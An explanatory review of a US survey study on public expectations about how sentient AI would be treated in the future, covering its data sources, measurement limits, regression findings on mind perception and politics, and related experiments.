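# World-making for a future with sentient AI: what a US survey asked, found and implies for policy

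## What the study asked and where its data came from

*World-Making for a Future with Sentient AI*, by Janet Pauketat, Ali Ladak and Jacy Reese Anthis (*British Journal of Social Psychology*, 2025), is a study of how adults in the United States expect people to treat AI systems that can feel. All three authors belong to the Sentience Institute, a think tank in New York; Ladak is also at the University of Edinburgh, and Anthis at Chicago and Stanford. They analysed answers from 2,401 people who filled in an online survey in 2021 or 2023. The survey team asked them to imagine a future in which sentient AI had become widespread, and then to rate six things about it from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("very much").

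Average ratings were near the middle of the scale. The use of sentient AI as subjects in scientific and medical research rated highest, at 3.43, followed by exploitation of AI labour at 3.25, and cruel treatment came last at 2.79. So respondents on the whole pictured a society that uses sentient machines more than one that treats them cruelly, though the highest and lowest ratings differ by only 0.64 points. The ratings describe how far each practice holds in the imagined world, so a respondent who chose 4 for exploitation could still have thought that world very unlikely.

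The survey defined sentience for respondents as the capacity to have positive and negative experiences, such as happiness and suffering. A household robot that dreaded being switched off would be sentient, but not one that felt nothing and backed away from a staircase only because a sensor tripped. "Digital mind" is a wider term for an AI system that has, or seems to have, mental faculties such as reasoning, emotion or agency. It includes a chatbot that talks convincingly about its moods, whether or not the chatbot feels anything.

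The moral circle is the set of beings whose interests a person or society thinks matter morally. Someone who objects to kicking a dog because it hurts the dog includes dogs in the circle. The Sentience Institute's *Our Perspective* credits Lecky with introducing the concept in 1869 and Singer with popularising it in 1981. The institute exists to expand the circle. *Introducing Sentience Institute* (Kelly Anthis and Jacy Reese Anthis, 2017), which announced its launch, describes its mission as finding out how best to do this and encouraging advocates to use the evidence.

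### World-making and the paper's model

The idea of world-making in the paper's title comes from *Social Psychology of and for World-Making* by Power, Zittoun and colleagues (2023). They criticize social psychologists for mostly studying people as if the world did not change, when much of what people do is a response to a future they have in mind. World-making is their name for the ways people, individually and together, help make their societies, their social relations and even their own ways of thinking. It begins when people imagine what could be, drawing on materials from their culture, such as books and films. What they imagine then guides what they do.

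Power and colleagues give an example from Ireland after its recession. Protesters there imagined a future in which water privatisation had made an unequal society even more unequal, and their fear of that future gave them a reason to protest. Power and colleagues also distinguish research *of* world-making, which describes how people do this, from research *for* world-making, in which researchers try to help people reach a future they want.

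Pauketat and colleagues borrow the concept of world-making and apply it to the distant future. To them, world-making is how people create that future through what they think, build, legislate and pass on to one another. Their model has three parts.

1. Psychological antecedents are what a person brings to the question: culture, emotions, attitudes, habits of thought. A readiness to see minds in machines is one of them.
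2. Expectations are the person's beliefs about the future, for example that companies will exploit sentient AI for its labour. Influence runs both ways between antecedents and expectations. Someone who sees minds in machines may come to expect a struggle over AI rights, and someone who has long pictured such a struggle may grow readier to see minds in machines.
3. Actions come out of both together. The authors list social movements, advocacy, legal frameworks and the choices of designers and engineers.

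"World-making for a future with sentient AI" gives an example of how the whole chain might work. If people expect AI to be subservient, they may pass laws that keep it in that role. Laws strengthen the norms that go with them, and those norms would then discourage people from including any AI in the moral circle, even one that deserved it.

The study covers only the loop between antecedents and expectations. None of its six outcomes measures actions, such as whether anybody voted, campaigned or designed anything. For the step from expectations to action, it relies on research about subjects other than AI. Bosone and colleagues (2023) found that people who saw positive visions of a greener future reported stronger intentions to act for the environment. Syropoulos and colleagues (2024) found that prompts to picture the long-term future raised support for laws protecting people who will live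 more than 1,000 years from now. These findings make the step to action plausible, but they concern intentions and opinions.

The data cannot show whether people's traits and attitudes influence their expectations or the other way around, because each person answered everything in a single survey. Pauketat and colleagues used regression, a method that estimates how an outcome changes with each of several predictors while the others stay fixed. They entered traits and attitudes as predictors and expectations as outcomes, but the data did not require that order. They also describe the survey as cross-sectional, with a separately recruited sample for each wave, so the data do not show how one person's beliefs and expectations changed between 2021 and 2023.

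### The AIMS survey and its waves

The data come from the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which the three authors designed in 2021 with Jamie Harris, then also at the institute. According to *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2022), they wanted to set a baseline for tracking public opinion and to compare moral consideration for AI with moral consideration for animals and the environment. They also wanted to learn which attitudes went with which kinds of people, and how well researchers could predict the public's answers. One of the survey's six sections covered an imagined future.

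The second main wave, reported by Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2023) under the same title, used the same method except for a small change in how respondents entered "never" and "already happened" on questions about timing. The change did not affect the six forecasts. This wave went out about half a year after the release of ChatGPT, so the two main waves allow a rough before-and-after comparison. The same spring and summer, Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023), in *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, ran a one-off supplement on AI risk, regulation and large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, later reported a third main wave, for which they questioned their usual national sample alongside one from Prolific, an online platform that recruits study participants.

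| Wave | When | Adults | In the world-making paper? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main 2021 | November–December 2021 | 1,232 | Yes |
| Main 2023 | April–May 2023 | 1,169 | Yes |
| Supplement 2023 | May–July 2023 | 1,099 | No |
| Main 2024 | November–December 2024 | 1,099 (national), 1,510 (Prolific) | No |

The newest answers in the world-making paper date from May 2023. The institute has since run another wave and another supplement, both in 2025 (Pauketat, 2026, *2025 End of Year Summary*).

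The team preregistered the survey by depositing their questions, hypotheses and methods in a public archive. The world-making paper is a later, exploratory analysis of the two main waves rather than a preregistered test. Pauketat and colleagues chose their predictors from earlier research and write that they made no directional hypotheses for the analysis.

For some predictors, the researchers had an explanation ready for either result. People who see more mind in current AI might expect kinder treatment of future AI, out of optimism or because seeing a mind tends to go with moral concern. Or they might expect crueller treatment, because they think humans will treat AI as they have treated animals. Since either result could be explained, finding one of them is a good reason to form a hypothesis but rather weak confirmation of it.

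The authors were also familiar with half of the data, since their report on the 2021 wave had included regressions of the forecasts on demographics and psychological tendencies. The analysis produced 156 estimates, from six outcomes with 26 predictor terms each, so some findings could have arisen by chance. The authors applied a false discovery rate correction, which limits the share of chance findings when researchers run many tests. A stronger check would be to repeat the analysis on new respondents. This should be feasible, because the 2024 wave followed the same method and its data are open.

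The predictor labelled "policy attitudes" is a respondent's average agreement with three global bans: on AI sentience, on AI-enhanced humans and on robot-human hybrids. The paper includes it in the regressions, alongside age and perceived threat, to see whether people who favour bans expect a different future from people who oppose them. It should not be read as a finding about what policies Americans want. The separate reports on each wave cover how many Americans favour such bans.

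### The survey as world-making, and its safeguards

Pauketat and colleagues describe their own survey as a form of world-making because members of the public who answer it have to imagine a future with sentient AI, and researchers, advocates, lobbyists and policymakers who read the results may act with that future in mind. In the paper's conclusion, they hope that such research will show where advocates could start to lay the groundwork for moral circle expansion, and so lower the risk of future suffering.

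This openness is welcome, but it raises an obvious worry. Respondents may pick up from the survey the very future that they then report.

Publishing the survey's results could change the attitudes it measured. Power and colleagues call this a "looping effect", in which social scientists' findings alter what they describe. In their example, Danes told pollsters they were willing to be vaccinated against Covid-19, the media reported it, and the reports reinforced that willingness. News that Americans expect sentient AI to be exploited might similarly make exploitation look normal, or it might lead people to oppose it. Nobody has measured which. Power and colleagues also want researchers to ask whether their findings help people create their own futures or help somebody impose a future on others, a question that is relevant to an institute with a preferred direction for the moral circle.

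Earlier questions could also have influenced the forecasts. Respondents had first gone through sections on the moral standing of AI, including the statement that torturing sentient AI is wrong. In their report on the 2021 wave, Pauketat and colleagues concede that the survey "likely implied" that sentient AI was possible, which may have swayed people who thought otherwise. The choice of topics also limited the answers, because all six forecasts concern how humans treat AI or how much its welfare matters. A respondent who mainly expected friendly companions or higher productivity had no way to report that. "World-making for a future with sentient AI" suggests both as topics for later studies.

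Pauketat, Ladak and colleagues preregistered the study in October 2021 and amended the preregistration that December after a change to the sampling. Preregistration makes it hard to quietly rewrite the questions or hypotheses once the answers are in. *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, the public dataset, also links to the questionnaires and analysis code, so a sceptic can rerun the analysis.

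The third is more unusual. Before collecting the 2021 data, the institute's researchers predicted the results for 77 items, giving each a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. *Data Publication for the 2021 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, 2022) reports that 53 of the results (69%) fell within their ranges. If the ranges had been well judged, about 62 would have. Of the 24 misses, 18 were underestimates, and the public showed more moral consideration for AI than the team had expected.

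That record counts against the suspicion that the researchers found what they were looking for. It is much weaker evidence against the suspicion that the questionnaire nudged people, because a questionnaire that encouraged sympathy for AI would also produce answers more sympathetic than predicted. Outside forecasters underestimated that sympathy too. Shortly before the data came out, Pauketat asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus what share of Americans would agree that the welfare of AI is one of the most important social issues in the world today. Their median guess was 3.67%, but 30.31% of respondents with an opinion agreed. The forecasters may have misjudged the public badly, or many respondents may have agreed with a statement they had hardly thought about, a possibility the researchers raise themselves. The recorded predictions also concern answers to single items, so they don't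 test the links between beliefs and expectations that are the paper's main results.

The direct way to test whether the framing affects the answers is to change it and compare the results. Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis began to do this in the 2023 supplement by repeating some of the main survey's items among questions about safety and dropping the word "sentient". In their report on the supplement, Pauketat and colleagues left the comparison to future research.

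## How the survey measured expectations, and where the measures can mislead

### Who answered

The polling company Ipsos recruited respondents for both waves from online panels, which are pools of people who have signed up to take surveys. It set quotas for age, gender, region, ethnicity, education and income to make the samples resemble the adult population in the census. In a joint analysis of these waves and the 2023 supplement, Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) report that they excluded earlier participants, so the two waves have no respondents in common.

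The quotas worked less well in 2021. That sample was 75% White and 45% aged 55 or over, compared with 61% and 39% in 2023. In their report on the 2021 wave, Pauketat and colleagues corrected for this by raking, which adjusts respondents' weights for one trait after another until the weighted sample matches the census on all of them. Weighting reduces precision because some respondents count more than others. The weighted 2021 sample was about as informative as 942 equally weighted respondents. Pauketat and colleagues put the equivalent figure for 2023 at 1,109, so weighting reduced precision very little that year.

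Those weights apply to the institute's reports on each wave. The world-making paper mentions no weighting, and its averages appear to be unweighted averages over all 2,401 people. About 68% of them were White and about 42% were aged 55 or over, compared with 58% and 38% in the 2023 census estimates. The regressions include age, ethnicity and the other quota traits as predictors, which deals with much of this problem for the links between beliefs and expectations but does not correct the averages.

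"Nationally representative" here means that the sample roughly matches the country on six traits, but it could still differ from the country in its attitudes to AI. In the 2024 wave, Pauketat and colleagues compared their usual panels with Prolific, which much research on digital minds relies on, and the results give some idea of how large such differences can be. Although they used Prolific's "Representative Sample" option, which sets quotas for traits including age, sex and ethnicity, the two samples differed significantly on 82% of items. Even a small gap can be statistically significant in samples of more than 1,000 people, but some of the gaps were not small. Average moral concern across eleven kinds of AI, from cleaning robots to digital copies of human brains, was 2.94 in the panel sample and 2.51 on Prolific.

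Differences in demographics and experience with AI explain little of the gaps between the Prolific and panel samples. Prolific users were more liberal and less religious, and 64% had had a conversation with a robot or AI, compared with 29% of the panel sample. The researchers estimated that these differences accounted for only 4.3% of the gap in moral concern. Prolific users also saw less mind in current AI than the panel sample did, although their demographics and experience predicted that they would see more.

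Reweighting alone can't turn Prolific answers into national estimates. The institute reasonably treats the panel sample as the better guide to the country, since it matches the census on more traits. But the comparison with Prolific should also lower confidence in the panels a little. If the two samples can disagree this much for unmeasured reasons, the panels may differ from the general public for such reasons too.

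### What respondents had to imagine

The survey defined its main terms on its pages. It defined "robots/AIs" as "intelligent entities built by humans", with or without a body, existing now or in the future, and gave as examples robots, virtual copies of human brains and computer programs that solve problems. Pauketat and colleagues write that they chose the term because it was clear and covered all AI systems, including the robots that people readily think of. To spare respondents effort, they left some other words undefined, including "welfare", which appears in a forecast.

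The survey asked respondents to imagine a future with widespread sentient AI. This let the researchers put the same questions to people who thought sentient AI impossible and to the 16% (in 2021) or 18% (in 2023) who believed it already existed. The instruction left out nearly everything else about that future, including its date, who owned the machines and what they were like. "World-making for a future with sentient AI" acknowledges that some respondents may have pictured human-like android companions with feelings, and others all-knowing software workers without bodies.

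"World-making for a future with sentient AI" treats the variety of futures that respondents may have pictured as an advantage, since many futures are possible and the averages cover a range of them. That is a fair defence of the averages, but it works less well for the regressions. People who readily see minds in machines may tend to picture androids, and it may be easier to imagine cruelty to an android than to a program. Those people would then forecast more cruelty because they were rating a different world, even if they agreed with everyone else about how humans would treat any given machine.

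### The six forecasts

All six forecasts began with the words "In this future world, to what extent". Respondents answered each on a sliding scale and saw them in random order, which spreads out any effect of one forecast on the next.

| Forecast | How the question went on | What a rating expresses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exploitation | "are robots/AIs exploited for their labor" | What happens to AI |
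| Cruelty | "are robots/AIs treated cruelly" | What happens to AI |
| Research use | "are robots/AIs used as subjects in scientific and medical research" | What happens to AI |
| Welfare | "is the welfare of robots/AIs an important social issue" | What is important |
| Advocacy | "is advocacy for robot/AI rights necessary" | What is necessary |
| Unhappiness reduction | "is it important to reduce the overall percentage of unhappy sentient robots/AIs" | What is important |

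The questions about exploitation, cruelty and research use asked for predictions about treatment, but "exploited" and "cruelly" also imply that the treatment is wrong. A respondent who expected robots to work around the clock without pay, and saw no problem with that, could honestly rate exploitation at 1. Research use is the most neutral of the three. The paper introduces it as research on AI without consent, but the question did not mention consent, so respondents could also have been thinking of willing subjects.

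The questions on welfare, advocacy and unhappiness mix prediction with value judgement. "An important social issue" could mean one that people in the imagined world argue about, or one that deserves their attention whether or not they argue about it. Answers about advocacy are even harder to interpret. One person might rate it at 1 because AI already has secure rights in the world they imagine, and another because they think machines should never have rights, so identical ratings can reflect very different views about AI rights.

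A high rating for unhappiness reduction means that the respondent thinks it important to make unhappy AI rarer. It does not measure how much unhappiness the respondent expects. The paper's discussion lists unhappiness, along with research use and exploitation, among the things that respondents expected more than cruelty, but the question cannot support that claim about unhappiness.

Only the unhappiness question repeated the word "sentient". For the other five, respondents had to remember from the instruction that they were being asked about sentient AI. Some may instead have rated the treatment of AI in general, including factory robots and programs that feel nothing.

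Each forecast also comes from a single question, so misreadings and careless drags of the slider don't partly cancel out as they would in an average of several questions. These errors add noise and usually make links with other measures look weaker than they are. The paper also doesn't mention a "no opinion" option for the forecasts, though it acknowledges that some people may have been unable to imagine such a future at all. Those people may well have left their answer near the middle, at 3. This makes an average close to 3 hard to interpret, because it could come from people who expect a moderate amount of exploitation or from people who have no idea.

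### The five predictor scales

Besides demographics and experience with AI, the researchers used five measures of psychology and attitudes as predictors. Each is an average over several items.

| Measure | What respondents rated | Items | Scale | Reliability (α) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mind perception | How far current AI can experience emotions, have feelings, think analytically and be rational | 4 | 0–100 | .82 |
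| Anthropomorphism | How far the average robot has consciousness, the average computer a mind of its own, the average AI intentions, the average digital simulation emotions | 4 | 0–10 | .94 |
| Techno-animism | Whether artificial beings contain a spirit; whether human, natural and artificial spirits can interact | 2 | 1–7 | .75 |
| Perceived threat | Whether AI may harm the respondent, people in the USA or future generations | 3 | 1–7 | .90 |
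| Ban index | Support for global bans on AI sentience, AI-enhanced humans and robot-human hybrids | 3 | 1–7 | .87 |

The last column gives Cronbach's alpha, which shows how closely the items in a scale are related. It usually ranges from 0 to 1, and all five scales are above the commonly accepted minimum of about .7. But the items can be consistent with each other without measuring what the scale is named for.

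Mind perception averages two items about feeling and two about thinking, so someone who gives current AI 90 on both thinking items and 10 on both feeling items gets the same score, 50, as someone who answers 50 throughout. In the 2023 supplement, Pauketat and colleagues asked about large language models and found that respondents' ratings of feelings and emotions formed a separate group from their ratings of analysis and rationality. Mind perception rose between 2021 and 2023, but this need not mean that more people thought AI could feel, because Pauketat and colleagues report that ratings of AI's ability to think analytically rose in particular.

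The researchers adapted their anthropomorphism scale from a measure of individual differences in how readily people see human qualities in nonhuman things, but their version has only technological items. This makes it hard to distinguish from mind perception (the two correlate at .68) and even harder to distinguish from techno-animism (.75). Random error in the anthropomorphism and techno-animism scales lowers the correlation between them, and the standard correction raises it to about .89. At that level the two scales measure nearly the same thing, so a regression has little information for separating their contributions.

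The threat items contain the word "may", so respondents who agree with them are saying only that harm is possible. Two of the three items in the ban index are about altering humans, so someone horrified by robot-human hybrids but untroubled by sentient AI would get a fairly high score.

The order of the questions matters here too. According to the report on the first wave, respondents answered the sections containing mind perception, threat and the bans before the forecasts, and the section on psychological tendencies, which included anthropomorphism and techno-animism, after them. They had therefore just spent several questions imagining a world full of sentient robots when they judged whether the average robot was conscious. If imagining that world made robots seem more conscious to some people than to others, it could have created part of the link between the forecasts and the anthropomorphism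 and techno-animism scales.

### Counting "no opinion" as neutral

On the ban and threat items, respondents could choose from three levels of disagreement and three of agreement, or tick "no opinion", which had no number. The researchers later converted the answers to a 7-point scale, with "strongly disagree", "disagree" and "somewhat disagree" as 1, 2 and 3, "no opinion" as 4, and the three levels of agreement as 5, 6 and 7.

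If a respondent agrees with a ban on AI sentience (6), has no opinion on a ban on AI-enhanced humans (4) and strongly agrees with a ban on robot-human hybrids (7), their ban index is (6 + 4 + 7) / 3, or 5.67. If the "no opinion" answer were left out, it would be (6 + 7) / 2, or 6.5. A respondent with no opinion on any of the bans scores 4, and so does one who strongly supports one ban, strongly opposes another and has no opinion on the third.

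In 2021, an average of 14.94% of respondents chose "no opinion" on each ban item and 10.78% on each threat item. Pauketat and colleagues considered leaving these people out, but decided that a smaller sample would make the results less reliable, and that the results could be biased if people without opinions differed from the rest. These are good reasons, but keeping these people in the sample meant scoring "no opinion" as a moderate view, exactly halfway between "somewhat disagree" and "somewhat agree", which may not be accurate.

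The percentages in the institute's reports, unlike the paper's results, leave out everyone with no opinion. If 60 people out of 100 agreed with a statement, 25 disagreed and 15 had no opinion, the reports would give agreement as 60 out of 85, or 71%.

### Yes-saying

Some people tend to agree with whatever a survey puts to them. Researchers usually guard against this by reversing some items, so that a person who agrees with everything contradicts themselves. None of the six forecasts is reversed. A higher number always means more of something, such as exploitation, cruelty or need for advocacy, so a person who habitually pushes sliders to the right will score high on all six.

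The answers show some signs of yes-saying. All six forecasts correlate positively with one another, at between .41 and .80. Respondents who expected more cruelty were also more likely to rate AI welfare an important issue (.58). This may be because cruelty would make welfare an issue, but yes-saying would produce the same pattern. It could also inflate the forecasts' correlations with mind perception, anthropomorphism and techno-animism, because a higher number always means more on those scales too.

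Pauketat and colleagues raised the possibility of yes-saying in their report on the 2021 wave. They were somewhat reassured that respondents also found AI threatening and endorsed its subservience to humans. Neither view is especially sympathetic to AI, so these answers are decent evidence that people were not just trying to look virtuous, but they don't rule out yes-saying because respondents expressed both views by agreeing with a statement.

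The supplement provides another check, because its researchers asked about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development in two ways. One version cited technology leaders who had called for a pause because of "profound risks to society and humanity", and the other cited critics who argued that AI research could bring enormous benefits. Anthis and colleagues report in their joint analysis that support was 69.1% with the advocates' framing and 65.9% with the critics', so it did not depend much on whose argument respondents had just read. But the proposal was the same both times, and someone inclined to say yes could have supported it in both versions. The question also concerned a policy, and a separate sample answered it, so we can learn little from it about whether yes-saying raised the forecasts.

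The same supplement includes a better test, a pair of opposite statements. Sentience Institute's *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey* reports that 71% agreed that they supported government regulation that slows AI development, and 37% agreed that they opposed it. The two figures would add up to about 100% if everyone had been consistent, but they add up to 108%, so roughly 8% or more must have agreed with both statements, through yes-saying or careless reading. That is too few to overturn a 71% majority, but enough to affect weak correlations. The supplement's attention check would not have caught these people, because the correct answer was "Agree".

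The best evidence that yes-saying did not create the paper's main results is its table of correlations. Perceived threat and the ban index also consist entirely of statements to agree with, so if yes-saying explained the links, both should correlate positively with the forecasts. Their correlations with the forecasts range from zero to −.18, which makes a general habit of agreeing an unlikely explanation. A habit specific to sliders could still explain the results, since respondents used sliders for the forecasts and for the three scales that correlate most strongly with them, but not for the threat and ban items. To rule that out, researchers could ask a random half of a new sample how *kindly* people treat AI in the imagined world, and see whether the same beliefs then predict lower ratings.

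## What Americans expected and which beliefs predicted it

### The averages and the spread around them

| Forecast | Average (1–5) | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research use | 3.43 | 1.11 |
| Exploitation | 3.25 | 1.24 |
| Unhappiness reduction | 3.05 | 1.22 |
| Welfare | 2.94 | 1.24 |
| Advocacy | 2.93 | 1.25 |
| Cruelty | 2.79 | 1.17 |

Pauketat and colleagues found that every forecast differed significantly from every other, except for welfare and advocacy, which are 0.01 points apart.

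The respondents differed from each other much more than the averages do. The standard deviation, which measures how far answers typically lie from the average, helps show whether the public shares a moderate view or is divided. It exceeds 1 for all six forecasts, which would be impossible if everyone had answered between 2 and 4. For advocacy, the average and standard deviation together imply that at least 18% of respondents gave a rating below 2 or above 4, and the true share is probably a good deal higher. Answers spread evenly along the whole slider would have a standard deviation of about 1.15, and five of the six forecasts exceed that.

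Some Americans think advocacy for AI rights will be very necessary and others think it will hardly be necessary at all, so it would be misleading to say that Americans think it will be moderately necessary. Part of this spread must be noise, because each forecast comes from a single question, but respondents' other answers predict a fair amount of it.

### How the regressions work

A regression predicts each person's rating from their other answers. It starts from a baseline and adds or subtracts an amount for each predictor. Political orientation, for example, runs from 1 (very liberal) to 5 (very conservative), and the regression for advocacy subtracts 0.12 points for each step towards conservative. The coefficient b, here −0.12, is the predicted difference between people who are one step apart in politics but alike in age, income, mind perception and everything else in the regression.

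Values of b are hard to compare across predictors because one point is a much bigger difference on a 7-point scale than on a 100-point scale. The standardised coefficient, β, avoids this problem by measuring differences in standard deviations. Mind perception has a β of 0.20 for welfare, so if one person's mind perception score is one standard deviation (about 24 points out of 100) higher than another's, the regression predicts a welfare rating 0.20 standard deviations (about a quarter of a point) higher.

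The table gives β for the main predictors and the share of variance in each forecast that all the predictors together explain. Values in parentheses were not significant after the false discovery rate correction.

| Forecast | Variance explained | Mind perception | Anthropomorphism | Techno-animism | Conservative orientation | Perceived threat | Ban index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
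| Exploitation | 12% | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.09 | −0.07 | (0.04) | (0.04) |
| Research use | 15% | 0.21 | 0.12 | (0.03) | −0.06 | (0.02) | (−0.01) |
| Cruelty | 22% | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.19 | −0.07 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Unhappiness reduction | 27% | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.15 | −0.11 | (0.03) | (−0.01) |
| Welfare | 35% | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.20 | −0.09 | (−0.03) | (−0.03) |
| Advocacy | 40% | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.26 | −0.11 | −0.06 | (−0.03) |

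The regression explains 40% of the variance in advocacy ratings, which is a lot for a survey of this kind, but individual ratings are still hard to predict. Guessing the average advocacy rating for everyone would give a typical error of 1.25 points, and the regression reduces this to about 0.97. For exploitation ratings, it reduces the error only from 1.24 to about 1.16.

The predictors account for answers about welfare, advocacy and unhappiness reduction better than for answers about how people will treat AI. This may be because respondents based their answers to the first three questions partly on their own values. People's beliefs about machine minds are probably more closely related to their values than to their guesses about how others will behave.

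### Which beliefs and traits mattered

Mind perception, anthropomorphism and a liberal orientation predicted higher ratings on all six forecasts. Techno-animism predicted higher ratings on every forecast except the one about research use. Pauketat and colleagues connect the political result with earlier research in which liberals relied more on ideas of harm and fairness and had a wider moral circle.

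Perceived threat and the ban index were much weaker predictors. People who felt more threatened by AI forecast slightly more cruelty and slightly less need for advocacy. Moving from the lowest to the highest point on the 7-point threat scale lowers the predicted advocacy rating by only about 0.3 points. People who favoured the bans also forecast slightly more cruelty. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that these people may see that developing such technologies could lead to cruelty, but the association is small (β = 0.05).

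Perceived threat and the ban index both predict expected cruelty in the regression, although neither has a simple correlation with it. One likely reason is that people who feel threatened also tend to see slightly less mind in AI, and people who see less mind tend to forecast less cruelty. This hides a weak positive link between threat and expected cruelty, which appears once the regression compares people who see the same amount of mind in AI.

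Older people gave higher ratings on everything except unhappiness reduction and cruelty. The paper suggests that younger people may be more optimistic about a moral future, or that older people may have seen enough of history to expect its injustices to continue. Non-religious people forecast more exploitation and cruelty and a greater need for advocacy. People with more exposure to AI and to stories about it gave higher ratings on research use, welfare and advocacy, but owning an AI device did not predict any of the ratings after statistical correction.

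### A worked example

A respondent who is one standard deviation above average on three measures, and average on everything else, would score about 70 out of 100 on mind perception, 6.1 out of 10 on anthropomorphism and 4.7 out of 7 on techno-animism.

For advocacy, the three values of β add up to 0.18 + 0.21 + 0.26 = 0.65. One standard deviation of advocacy is 1.25 points, so the regression predicts a rating 0.65 × 1.25 ≈ 0.81 points above average, or 3.74. For exploitation, the sum is 0.37 and the standard deviation is 1.24 points, so the predicted rating is 0.46 points above average, or 3.71.

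A respondent one standard deviation below average on all three has a predicted rating of 2.12 for advocacy and 2.79 for exploitation. So people who see little mind in machines still expect a fair amount of exploitation, but don't think it calls for much advocacy. People who see a lot of mind in machines rate the two about equally.

Politics has a smaller effect. Moving four steps, from very conservative to very liberal, adds about 0.5 points (4 × 0.12) to the predicted advocacy rating and about 0.3 to the exploitation rating.

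The example changes all three beliefs together because they are strongly correlated (.59 to .75). For the same reason, the sum of their coefficients is more reliable than any single coefficient.

Techno-animism may fail to predict research use because of this overlap. Its simple correlation with research use (.27) is about the same as with exploitation (.26), but only the link with exploitation remains significant in the regressions. The confidence intervals for the two coefficients overlap (−0.02 to 0.06 for research use and 0.02 to 0.11 for exploitation), so the results don't establish that a belief in machine spirits matters for one and not the other. The ranking of the beliefs also depends on the outcome. Anthropomorphism is the more consistent predictor of the forecasts, but in their report on the 2021 wave, Pauketat and colleagues found that techno-animism predicted moral consideration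 more strongly and consistently than anthropomorphism did.

### Little change between 2021 and 2023

The regressions also include the survey year. No forecast changed significantly between the two waves after correction, although slight declines in the forecasts for welfare and unhappiness reduction were significant before it.

A non-significant result can hide a large change if the estimate is imprecise, so the confidence intervals are more informative. They show which changes are reasonably compatible with the data:

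| Forecast | Estimated change, 2021 to 2023 | Confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exploitation | −0.09 | −0.19 to 0.01 |
| Cruelty | −0.07 | −0.16 to 0.02 |
| Research use | −0.02 | −0.11 to 0.06 |
| Advocacy | −0.04 | −0.12 to 0.04 |
| Unhappiness reduction | −0.11 | −0.19 to −0.02 |

The estimate for welfare is −0.09, so any change was probably smaller than about 0.2 points on the 5-point scale. All six estimates are negative, but the same people made all six forecasts, so this is weaker evidence of a general decline than six independent estimates would be.

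These estimates compare people with equal levels of mind perception and perceived threat, both of which rose between the waves. In the institute's report on the 2023 wave, Pauketat and colleagues compared the two years without these controls. They found nine significant changes in 93 comparisons, and none of the changes they highlight involves the six forecasts. Their weighted averages for 2021 alone were also close to those for both waves, at 3.26 for exploitation, 3.40 for research use and 3.08 for unhappiness reduction, each within 0.03 points of the combined figure.

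People's picture of a future with sentient AI stayed much the same, even though ChatGPT came out between the two survey waves. Perhaps that picture comes more from films and novels than from the news.

### Why people who see minds expect worse treatment

People who see more mind in AI expect more exploitation, cruelty and research use. They also think its welfare will be more important and advocacy for its rights more necessary. These results partly match both explanations that Pauketat and colleagues had proposed. Moral inclusion would explain the concern for AI's welfare and rights, and an expectation that humans will treat AI as they have treated animals would explain the predictions of harsh treatment.

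Someone who believes that AI can suffer may think that this suffering matters and also doubt that other people will care. Many people think this way about factory farming. In discussing their results, Pauketat and colleagues suggest that seeing AI as a kind of person may lead people to expect a morally worse future for it, and so encourage them to act now to prevent that future. Their report on the 2023 wave describes a similar danger, that humans might acknowledge that AI is sentient, as they do with farmed and wild animals, and still not give it the protection it needs.

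Other research supports the idea that people who see a mind in something tend to feel moral concern for it. *Predicting the Moral Consideration of Artificial Intelligences* (Pauketat and Anthis, 2022) tested a wide range of psychological predictors on 300 US adults. The strongest predictors included techno-animism, being a science fiction fan, positive emotions towards AI, and substratism, which is prejudice against beings not made of biological material. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) describes mind perception and attitudes to moral standing as closely linked, though not necessarily in a straightforward way.

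The comparison with animals has less support in the data. Vegans forecast 0.62 points less cruelty than meat-eaters (confidence interval 0.27 to 0.97 points less). On this account they should forecast more, because they have often thought hard about how humans treat animals. However, the coefficients imply that the sample included only about 30 vegans, so this result is far from a refutation.

The link between mind perception and forecasts of cruelty may also come from the word "cruelty" itself. People wouldn't normally call rough treatment of a toaster cruel. Respondents who think of AI as mindless may therefore rate cruelty at 1 however roughly they expect people to treat it, and that alone would produce the link. If so, the link should be weaker for research use, because that question contains no moral word. Techno-animism fits this pattern (β = 0.19 for cruelty and 0.03 for research use),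 but mind perception predicts research use better than it predicts cruelty. This may be because half of the mind perception scale is about thinking and rationality, and people impressed by AI's abilities might expect researchers to find more uses for it. That is a guess, since there are no separate results for thinking and feeling.

Response habits, rather than these beliefs, could produce the same pattern. Threat and the ban index correlate with exploitation and cruelty at .00 or −.01, which is evidence against a general habit of agreeing but not against a habit of pushing sliders to the right. A slider habit should raise all six forecasts by about the same amount, so it can't explain why mind perception correlates at .51 with advocacy but only .28 with exploitation, though it could explain a good part of the .28. The link between seeing minds and expecting harsh treatment is therefore more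 open to doubt, although it is also the more surprising result.

Conservatives gave lower ratings on all six forecasts, which is some evidence that respondents were not habitually choosing high values on sliders. Respondents also placed their politics on a slider, with "very conservative" at the high end, so people with that habit would have seemed conservative and given high forecast ratings.

### What experiments add

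All these results are correlations, so they don't show whether one belief causes another. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) tested part of this question in four preregistered experiments with 2,702 US adults, reported in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*. Participants read about Corion, a fictional "smart artificial assistant". In one version Corion was sentient and felt intense pleasure when a breeze cooled the room, while in another it felt nothing. Other versions varied whether Corion was autonomous, meaning able to act independently and choose its own goals. Participants then rated Corion's mind and answered questions about the moral treatment of AI in general, the threat from AI and the three bans.

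Participants were randomly assigned to read different versions, so a difference between the groups can be attributed to the description. In the experiment that varied only sentience (256 participants), describing Corion as sentient raised ratings of its mind by about 45 points out of 100. Moral consideration rose far less. Agreement that considerations of fairness apply to AI rose by about 0.4 points on a 7-point scale, and a broader measure of how people should treat AI rose by about 0.3 points, just short of statistical significance.

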